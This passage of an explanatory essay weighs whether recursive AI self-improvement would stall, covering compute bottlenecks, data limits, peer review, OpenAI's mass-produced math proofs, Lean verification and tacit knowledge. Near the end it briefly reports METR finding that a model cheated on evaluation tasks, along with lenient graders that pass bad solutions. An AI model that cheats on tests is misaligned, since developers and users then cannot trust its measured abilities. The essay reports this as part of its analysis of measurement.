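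Even the best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics allows, so the type of hardware may set a lower ceiling. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second, and it runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts. On these figures, the brain gets between 35 and 350 times as much computation from the same energy. The comparison is crude because nobody knows which events in a brain to count as operations. Even if the brain is that efficient, silicon may not be able to match it.

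The type of algorithm sets a lower ceiling, because even a perfectly designed neural network might be a poor way to use a given chip. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* illustrates how quickly a fixed method can stop producing gains, using the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. Applied to itself, the program might gain 20 per cent on the first pass and 3 per cent on the second. After a few more passes it would gain nothing, leaving it about 24 per cent faster than when it started. To go further, someone or something would have to invent a different kind of optimiser.

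Nobody can observe how much more efficient AI software could become, so arguments about it rely mainly on comparisons with human learning. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving company Waymo needed to train its cars. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. Even so, it suggests that learning methods much more efficient than today's are possible. A thousandfold gain would take about ten doublings of efficiency, and the comparison doesn't show whether researchers could achieve them without first changing the hardware.

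Data looks like the nearest limit, because companies have already used much of the best human-produced material. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls the best data obtainable from human experts and their work the "human-quality ceiling". To go above it, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist. The essay argues that they can, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. If so, progress becomes harder at this level but doesn't stop, and the term "ceiling" is misleading.

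An explosion could also stall below all these levels if the first systems could not make the next discovery. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns against assuming that self-improvement would continue to the limits of intelligence and therefore produce perfectly rational systems. Two explosions that started from different systems might end at different levels.

### Proofs about closed systems

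Some formal results seem to set a much lower limit. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* reports a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program in a self-improving series grows no faster than the logarithm of n. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it.

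Someone can reproduce the nth program from just the first program and the number n by running the self-improvement process n times. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits. After a million rounds, the latest program therefore contains only about 20 bits more information than the first, plus a fixed number of bits for the instructions.

A program can become much more able without gaining much information in this sense. The rules of chess fit on a page, and the program AlphaZero mastered the game in four hours by playing against itself. If its random choices come from a fixed formula, the trained program contains hardly more information than the rules and the learning method. It still plays far better than it did before training, because training has worked out consequences that were implicit in the rules.

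Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make the same point using a list with one marked position. The complete list determines where the mark is, but someone who has read only part of it may not know. If the list has 1,024 positions, learning where the mark is provides 10 bits of information, and reading half the list provides 5.5 bits on average. Searching further gives the reader more usable information, although the list never changes.

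Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program could rewrite itself into one that solves a given problem, the rewriting would count as part of the solution, so the original program could already solve the problem. This argument works only if "can solve" ignores time, so that a student who will pass an exam after three years of study counts as able to pass it today.

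Mahoney's theorem also assumes that the program receives no information from outside, so it doesn't apply to a system that runs experiments. A program that measures the boiling point of a new compound, or reads the result of a training run, receives information that no one could reconstruct from its original code and the number of rounds.

Zenil and colleagues examine a language model that learns only from its predecessor's output. Training rewards the new model for reproducing the old one's probabilities, so the best possible result under this objective is an exact copy. Any difference counts as an error, and there is no reason to expect the errors to be improvements.

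Each model learns from a finite sample, so rare outputs can disappear. In the paper's simplest model, each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs, and expected diversity, the probability that two random outputs differ, falls by a fraction 1/N each time. With a sample of 1,000 outputs, expected diversity would take 693 generations to halve. But an output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next sample, and later generations can't recover it.

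A small amount of outside data can prevent this drift. Suppose that outside data makes up half the training mix in the first generation, a third in the next, then a quarter, and so on. After 99 generations the outside share has fallen to 1 per cent, and the gap between the model and the outside data, ignoring sampling errors, has also fallen to 1 per cent of its original size. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. The gap shrinks towards zero only if the sum of the outside shares grows without limit over the generations.

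The paper's title is more sweeping than its argument. According to the title, self-improvement and the singularity are not near without "symbolic model synthesis", but Zenil and colleagues use this term for any method of building and testing explicit explanations, and they accept that a neural network could do it. They also count experiments, proof checkers and the rules of a game as outside signals. A machine could therefore produce all its own training data and still improve, as long as something independent determined which results were good.

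A system that works on questions without clear answers still has a practical problem, because it may have to improve its own tests as well as its answers. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided judgement of its own work at the bottom. They find that the self-improvement demonstrated so far is strongest where the signals are most reliable. They also cite evidence that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Experiments remove the theoretical limit, but they take time and chips.

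### Faster thinking and slow experiments

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing power rises rapidly, from an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of simulated people. If their minds and their world speed up together, the only change they notice is that events outside seem to slow down. If the extra computing power goes into adding people, the society may invent things faster, but none of its members has become more intelligent.

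Speeding up thinking alone helps, because each person can think longer about each observation and should make better decisions. But there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a chemist still has to wait for a chemical reaction to finish. Extra speed is most useful in mathematics and programming, where thinking is most of the work, and least useful where the next step depends on a slow measurement.

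Hutter also doubts that an intelligence explosion could happen on a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and it conflicts with the standard model, in which more efficient software can multiply the AI workforce on the same chips. His distinction still applies to that workforce, because a thousand times as many AI researchers would not make the research a thousand times as fast if they all had to wait for results.

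Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how the time taken by tests limits the speed of research. A simulated researcher chooses which hypothesis to test next. A more intelligent researcher chooses useful hypotheses more often, but each test still takes the same time. In the model, a perfect researcher always picks a useful hypothesis. If an ordinary one does so deliberately a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses, the perfect researcher can be at most ten times as fast. The advantage is smaller when guesses succeed more often, and falls to about 5.3 times when a tenth of all hypotheses are useful.

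In the simulations, the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical field, where a test took 100 units, but 9.4 units in a digital field, where a test took one. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes a large part of AI research.

The tenfold cap depends on how good the ordinary researcher is and on the assumption that intelligence affects only which hypothesis to test. A better researcher might also design better tests. If one of 1,000 hypotheses is true, testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, whereas tests that each rule out half of those remaining would find it in ten. Luuk's model does support the narrower conclusion that if an indispensable test takes six months, no amount of intelligence will produce its result sooner.

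### Chips and researchers

AI research needs chips as well as researchers, because new ideas about training have to be tested. If AI systems multiplied the number of researchers while the number of chips stayed the same, the extra researchers might not have the chips to run their experiments. How much this would slow research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other.

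Suppose labour (L) and experiments (K) have equal weight, both start at 1, and the elasticity is 0.5. Economists' usual formula then gives:

research output = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

Multiplying labour by 10 while experiments stay at 1 raises output to 1.82, and multiplying it by 1,000 raises it to 1.998. Even unlimited labour can only double output. Such a cap exists only when the elasticity is below 1, and within that range it varies enormously, as the table shows.

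| Research labour | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no cap | no cap |

At an elasticity of 0.9, the cap would be 512. A sceptic therefore has to show that the elasticity between labour and chips is well below 1. An elasticity just below 1 would make them what economists call complements, but the cap would be too high to prevent an explosion.

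Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on four AI companies and got conflicting answers. In the version of their model that counts all the computing power used for research, labour and computing power were substitutes, so there was no cap. They were complements in the version that takes into account the size of the leading models. Model size matters because a company whose chips and models both grow tenfold has ten times as much computing power for research but can't run any more experiments at close to full size.

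Which version is right depends on how well small experiments predict what works in large models. If an idea that works in a small model nearly always works in a large one, researchers can test many ideas with little compute, but if many ideas succeed or fail only at full size, they will have to run tests that take much more.

Defenders can reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so both inputs in the formula grow and the cap no longer applies. They can add that better researchers would learn more from each experiment. Both replies are reasonable, but the first is much weaker if the useful experiments have to keep pace with increasingly capable models.

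Forethought argues that data problems probably wouldn't stop an explosion, but it concedes that some algorithmic advances help only when developers train models with more computing power and data. If progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, the estimate of r should also be halved. Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 would become 0.6, and progress would no longer accelerate. Forethought says this could "very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion.

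In a 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Tom Davidson said that fully automating AI research might make software progress ten times as fast, but that bottlenecks might prevent this. He also guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. An intelligence explosion on fixed chips would have to proceed without most of what drove the other half.

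The recent evidence from Anthropic is consistent with a severe bottleneck but doesn't establish one. With an elasticity of 0.5, the twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported would raise output 1.85 times, which is close to the doubled pace METR found. Almost all the possible gain would then have already happened. But the staff figure is unreliable, and duplicated effort would explain the gap between the twelvefold gain and the doubled pace equally well. METR also foresaw no serious bottleneck in the following year, which would be surprising if the company were already close to the cap.

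### Data that does not exist yet

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems confined to a data centre could automate AI research without becoming superintelligent at most other things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Such systems would keep improving on their own tests, but the improvement would not carry over to the outside world.

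Reed thinks a system has to practise a task to become good at it, and that for most tasks the necessary records don't exist. Programming is an exception, because the written code is the work itself. Most of what the internet has on running a company or negotiating a ceasefire is description and advice. He compares learning from this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example would not help if there were no relevant examples.

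He doesn't expect simulation to fill the gap either. A simulated market would need to include real customers' preferences, which nobody knows until they choose. He also points to a popular programming benchmark, where the software's human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. If graders make that many mistakes in programming, they are likely to do worse on vaguer tasks.

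A system might not need to practise every task before being deployed if it had first found a much better way to learn. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train a network to master either game. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images and sound. A system that could learn a job from as few examples as a person needs might gather those examples within months.

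Reed replies that researchers can't tell which learning algorithms are best without a wide range of real problems to test them on. But AI research is itself a complex real-world task that AI companies do in-house, so they can watch their systems fail at it, build new training problems and try again. Reed's argument therefore gives little reason to doubt that machines could become much better at AI research. It gives more reason to doubt the further claim that they would soon surpass people at everything else.

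Even within AI research, Forethought expects data problems to slow progress. Current models can use a technique because they were trained on millions of explanations and examples written by people. When an AI system invents a technique, no such material exists, and the next model may be worse at using the new technique than older ones. The developer would have to generate the material or find ways for models to learn from less of it. Training data would also become harder to improve once it was better than anything human experts could supply.

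According to the essay, these problems would slow every step by roughly the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if each improvement took 50 per cent longer, a series that would have taken 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on would take 18, 9, 4.5 and so on. Each step would still be shorter than the last, but the whole series would take three years instead of two.

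This depends on the delay staying proportional. Suppose the same steps, which would otherwise take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, also need new data that takes 1, 2, 4 and 8 months to collect. They then take 13, 8, 7 and 9.5 months, so progress speeds up at first and then slows down. Forethought's assumption is plausible for new training techniques, because each one appears before there is a body of material explaining it. It is less plausible for skills that require longer and longer real-world trials.

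Much of the remaining disagreement is about how quickly money could solve the problem. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. But the chief executive of one supplier said that the number of suitable experts limits how fast his company can build training tasks. Reed suspects that collecting data from specialised work, learning how to use it and collecting it again would stretch the transition by several years. A delay that long would rule out the forecasts in which superintelligence arrives within a year of automated research, but not an explosion on Chalmers's timescale, which allows decades.

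### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects many small frictions, rather than any single barrier, to make AI progress look more linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) identifies three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: that models can keep building better models, that each improvement leads to a larger one, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He accepts that AI will become central to its own development, but thinks friction will undermine these assumptions.

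One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An AI agent can run hundreds of experiments to improve a single score, but a model with a better score isn't always more useful. In Lambert's experience, over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving a single score.

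He also expects losses to grow with scale, because more agents and computing power bring more repetition. His argument depends on this, because a constant loss would only delay the process. If friction cuts the capability gain per cycle from 10 to 7 per cent, a tenfold rise takes 35 cycles instead of 25. At three months a cycle, that is under nine years instead of just over six. For progress to stay linear, the percentage gain must keep shrinking.

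A reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction is permanent or would lessen as models get better at dividing up research. Epoch AI distinguishes three cases, based on how fast the ability to organise parallel research improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

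Lambert's forecast is more pessimistic than the last of these cases, because linear progress is slower than exponential. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled is evidence against a steady linear trend over that year. But the doubling may be a one-off gain from handing over the easiest work. The losses Lambert describes would show up mainly afterwards, when the remaining work is harder to divide and to score.

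## Can a self-improving system do without scientific institutions and peer review?

A self-improving system could probably do without journals and conferences, but it would still need something to catch its mistakes. In human science, institutions do much of this checking, slowly. If nothing can replace them, they would limit how fast the system could improve, however many AI researchers a company can run. Evidence from 2026, mostly from mathematics, suggests that machines can do some of the checking very quickly, but that people still find faults the machines miss.

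### The argument from institutions

The sceptical argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Research progresses only if researchers can build on earlier claims, so someone has to check those claims and others have to accept them.
2. Scientific institutions, such as journals, conferences and rival laboratories, do the checking.
3. These institutions work at a limited pace, because they depend on qualified people with limited time.
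4. A self-improving system has to build on checked claims.
5. So a self-improving system can't progress faster than institutions can check its claims.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a classic defence of premise 1 in his essay *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Nobody directs them, but each watches what the others have fitted and looks for the next step. Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* likens this to a market, in which prices coordinate people who never meet. Working on the puzzle this way succeeds only if the pieces already fitted are in the right place. Polanyi thought scientists could maintain common standards because each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlapping neighbourhoods together cover all of science.

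Premise 2 draws mostly on the work of the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1942 listed "organised scepticism" among the norms of science. Scientists are supposed to withhold judgement until they have examined the evidence, whoever makes the claim. The scepticism is organised because rivals and referees question researchers' work, so it doesn't rely on researchers doubting their own. Merton described the goal of science as "the extension of certified knowledge", a phrase Cosmos Institute quotes.

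In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. Researchers often can't see their own assumptions, so they need criticism from people who don't share them. She concluded that objectivity belongs to communities, which are objective to the extent that they have recognised places for criticism, change their views in response, share some standards and treat their qualified members as intellectual equals. A million copies of one AI model might fail this test because they would all start from the same assumptions, though a more varied community of machines might pass it.

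### Certifying knowledge and filtering errors

None of these writers had self-improving machines in mind, and the argument built on their work uses two different ideas of what institutions do.

On the certification view, knowledge is what a community has certified. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) points out that mathematicians have settled what is true by consensus for centuries, which gives this view some support. If so, premises 1 and 2 are close to true by definition. A theorem that nobody has reviewed may be correct, but it is not yet part of mathematical knowledge, and a machine cannot change that by working faster.

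On this view, though, Premise 4 fails. If a company discovers a training method that halves its costs, the method works whether or not anyone has certified it, and the company can use it the same day and never tell anyone. By METR's estimate, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace of progress while keeping many of the details secret.

On the filter view, institutions matter because they remove errors. This makes premise 4 plausible, since a system that builds on false claims will waste its effort or make itself worse. But premise 2 then only describes how people currently filter errors. If something else can filter them equally well and faster, the conclusion doesn't follow.

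So premise 2 depends on the certification view and premise 4 on the filter view, and neither view supports both premises. A sceptic can repair the argument by adopting the filter view and arguing that no substitute for institutions is both reliable and fast. This empirical claim could be true for some kinds of research and false for others.

### A step that cannot be hurried

Suppose the sceptic is right that people have to do some of the checking at their usual pace. If human review now takes 20 per cent of each cycle of improvement, the process could never run more than five times faster than it does today, even if machines did everything else instantly.

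Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work can't go any faster, and the rest goes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

| Share of the cycle that stays at human pace | Everything else 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20 per cent | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

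Capping the speed-up at fivefold does not rule out an intelligence explosion. If each cycle lasts six months and raises capability by 10 per cent, a tenfold rise takes 25 cycles, or twelve and a half years. A fivefold speed-up cuts that to two and a half years, which easily meets Chalmers's standard of "within decades".

The sceptic's case is stronger if reviewers can't keep up with the volume. The formula assumes that review takes the same time in every cycle, but review takes longer when claims queue up. Suppose reviewers can check 100 claims a month and researchers have been producing 80. If AI raises output tenfold, to 800, the backlog grows by 700 claims a month. After a year it contains 8,400 claims, and a new claim would wait seven years.

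An AI company can avoid much of this queue by testing a new model instead of checking each of the thousand ideas that went into it. But if the result is disappointing, the test won't show which of the ideas was wrong.

A company or government could also require human review of a system that could improve itself without it. Chalmers would call this a defeater. The review could slow an explosion as much as an unavoidable step would, but only while everyone complied.

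### Reviewers under load

The number of AI papers already strains the field's peer review. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 21,600 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, up from about 9,500 in 2020. It had about 20,500 reviewers, so at four reviews per paper, each would have to read about four papers in a few weeks, on top of their normal work.

Conferences have coped with this growth by recruiting authors as reviewers, so the number of reviewers rises with the number of papers. That arrangement breaks down if AI systems write the papers, because a company that can produce one acceptable paper can produce thousands without adding a reviewer. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by AI to a workshop at another conference, ICLR, with the organisers' consent. One scored well enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew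 it as agreed. Workshops accept weaker papers than the main conference does, and Sakana's researchers judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) argues that peer review depends on having enough qualified people to read the work, and that no community could evaluate ten times as many papers as now. He thinks AI reviewers would not remove the problem, because someone would have to check them. AI reviewing had already begun when he wrote. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that the detection company Pangram Labs had classified 21 per cent of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as fully AI-generated. Pangram sells its detector, so it has an interest in finding a problem, but many authors had also complained about such reviews.

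His more important objection is that AI reviewers would share the errors of AI authors. In science, he writes, the people who check a result are largely independent of those who produced it. In an automated process, the same underlying models may do both jobs, so a second check is only "an echo" of the first.

Without independent checks, a self-improving system can end up keeping many useless changes. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to its own training, of which 100 are real improvements. A test passes 90 per cent of the real improvements and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the rest, so it approves 90 good changes and 90 useless ones. A second test with the same error rates, but independent errors, leaves 81 good changes and 9 useless ones. If the second test makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it removes nothing, and half of the approved changes are still useless.

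Jeannot overestimates the independence of human reviewers, who often learned the same methods from the same textbooks. He notes himself that whole fields of psychology and medicine shared faulty assumptions until attempts at replication exposed them. Automatic checks can also be independent of the system they check. A program that verifies proofs follows fixed rules and has none of a language model's biases, so mathematics is a good place to look for a substitute for peer review.

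### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of that computing power at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

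Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third, perhaps because some people count problems and others count manuscripts. By either count, most of the release had no machine check, so people would have to read it.

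Reading the proofs that OpenAI released has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who specialises in machine-checked proof, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called the release one of the biggest events in mathematical history, but wrote that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group of mathematicians advising OpenAI described publication as the start of a process, because people needed time to absorb the work.

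OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. It said it had found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

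The withdrawals are a small example of what is right in premise 4. One unnoticed mistake spoiled three papers, and other results in the release have similar dependencies. Its solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other results that nobody had confirmed. If the solution's own argument and those two results each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 73 per cent. For a chain of ten such arguments, it would be only 35 per cent. A system that kept building on its own unchecked work would soon have little reason to trust its later results.

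By late November, mathematicians had confirmed only a small part of the release. Someone outside OpenAI had rerun the machine check on its most famous result, which concerns the Riemann zeta function and the spacing of prime numbers. The formal statement of that theorem is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended theorem. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the other results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. Infobae still put the formally checked share at 42 per cent, the same as in the first week, so either little new formal checking had appeared or reporters were repeating an old number.

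OpenAI had checked its earlier work more thoroughly. In February it attempted ten research problems set by mathematicians and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In August it released ten results with a Lean proof of each (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Automatic checking had removed part of the expert-review bottleneck, but by October OpenAI had a model that could produce results faster than the company formalised them, so formalisation became a bottleneck too.

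### What a proof checker leaves to people

A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. It can't show that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and Leech and colleagues noted in the first week that nobody had yet confirmed this across the release. It also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate the second gap with an example. They took a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it produced a valid proof using the correct factors, so the valid Lean code was not evidence that the written proof was correct.

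They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's most publicised result, a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. In one step, the paper states a stronger bound than the Lean code proves. They say the paper needs the same peer review as any other, but don't claim that it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

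Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in general, translating mathematical prose faithfully into formal code is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that an ordinary paper is hard to translate.

How much these gaps matter depends on how the system will use the result. A system that only needs to know whether a theorem is true can use the Lean proof and ignore the paper. If it needs to learn a method from the paper and apply it elsewhere, a false argument for a true conclusion could mislead it.

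OpenAI's claim about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, shows how little checking may be left to humans. The company says its models had written a proof that the theory exists mathematically by 9 September. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes the company as saying it waited for the Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. It announced the result ten days later, and a committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they had compared the formal statement with the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page text.

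The machine check took 37 days, and the committee gave its verdict 15 days after the announcement, so most of the delay came from machines rather than people. The case is strange on the certification view, because the committee certified an argument on the community's behalf without having followed it. It is a success on the filter view, provided the committee read the statement correctly.

Machine checking is also getting faster. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. If formalising and verifying always took 17 hours, the whole process could become only about six times faster, even if the model solved the problem instantly. But Anthropic needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September,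 and by November it could do it in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast.

In some respects machines now filter errors better than journals did. Quanta Magazine reports that the start-up Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising a famous theorem about finite groups. A 2013 proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes had not been completely checked until a computer verified it in November 2026. But people still had to judge the machines' work. In May, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, and experts found the work full of errors.

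No program can yet decide in the same way whether a result is worth having. Buzzard set aside 23 of his 30 manuscripts as irrelevant, whether or not they were correct. Reviewers judge a result's worth partly from experience they have never written down.

### Is a training run a good enough referee?

Defenders of the explosion argument can reply that AI research inside a company doesn't need a journal. Engineers can test a proposed training method by training a small model with it and measuring whether the model performs better, so nobody has to be persuaded that the method works. Such a test also brings in information from outside the system, which removes the limit that Zenil and colleagues describe for models that learn only from their predecessors.

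This reply defeats the argument in its original form. Companies already build on private results without waiting for publication, and a training run can take hours, while a conference takes months. But someone still has to interpret the score a run produces. This is easy when a change is only meant to reduce the computing power needed for training, because reaching the same score with less computing power shows that the change worked. It is harder when the aim is to make a model better at research, because the developer needs a test of research ability.

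Audits in 2026 found faulty tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems that companies had long used to compare their models, even though programming should be one of the easiest abilities to test, since software either works or fails. A faulty task's tests can reject correct solutions, so that a better model may get no credit, or accept bad ones, so that a developer may reward its model for work that users would throw away. Reed's example of graders that were more lenient than the software's own maintainers suggests that tests commonly accept bad solutions.

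Measurements can also depend on a scoring convention. METR found that one model's time horizon depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It completes 40 without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 40. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 per cent of the time, so its 50 per cent horizon is shorter than eight hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the horizon is longer than eight hours. Excluding those 20 tasks leaves 40 successes in 80, and the horizon is exactly eight hours.

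All the runs in this example are the same, and another training run wouldn't settle which score to use, because that depends on what the measurement is for. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a day's work unsupervised should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it could do if its developers trained the cheating out might exclude the runs where it cheated.

A self-improving system would therefore need to notice when its tests had stopped measuring what it needed. The process has one such check built in, because a successor that isn't really better at research will produce fewer improvements in the next cycle. But this signal arrives a generation late, when the developer may already have spent months training the wrong model. It is also hard to interpret, because progress could have slowed for other reasons.

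So far, people have found many of these faults, usually by auditing a test rather than by reviewing a paper for a journal. An outsider who knows something a company doesn't can also correct its claims without a journal. In October 2025, OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, immediately objected that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

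Longino's account explains these cases better than a defence of peer review itself does. Journals are a slow way to bring in critics with different assumptions, and auditors, competitors and users can also fill that role. A company could also train separate AI critics on different material, though it is uncertain whether their errors would be independent enough. Until such critics exist and work well, the system will probably still rely on some human criticism, and the returns from a larger AI workforce will depend partly on how much work each critic can usefully check.

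### The pace of institutions outside the laboratory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions will slow AI mainly during adoption rather than research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. They expect adoption to take decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, got little benefit from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

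The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are a good reason not to expect a new method to transform the economy within months. They are a much weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, which concerns what machines can do rather than how widely people use them. An AI company can use its own model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Most of the delays would begin after a system had already become more capable.

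They also argue that slow adoption slows development, because developers need experience with real users to make a product reliable. This part of their case does apply to self-improvement. Their example is self-driving cars, which companies had to introduce cautiously because failures on public roads could kill people. A company can improve programming tools on its own servers. But if a medical model needs a two-year trial to show whether its advice helps patients, its developer gets one result every two years, however quickly it can train the next version.

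## Does tacit knowledge hold a self-improving system back?

Researchers rely on tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down and sometimes cannot. It probably slows self-improvement without limiting how far it can go. The delay should be smaller in AI research than in laboratory science, because most AI research is done on computers, which keep records of the work and often run trials quickly. Machines have more trouble judging which questions and results are worth pursuing. In a 2026 test, AI agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but experts rejected the papers they produced.

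### Polanyi's claim

Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was that a person can recognise a friend's face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. A witness can build a likeness for the police from drawn noses, mouths and hairlines. But *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works only because the witness can already match each drawing against the remembered face. The finished likeness shows what the face looks like but doesn't explain how the witness recognises it.

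Polanyi thought research was similar. Students learn it as apprentices to skilled researchers. Writing out more rules would not remove the need for apprenticeship, since people need unwritten skill to understand a rule and apply it to a new case.

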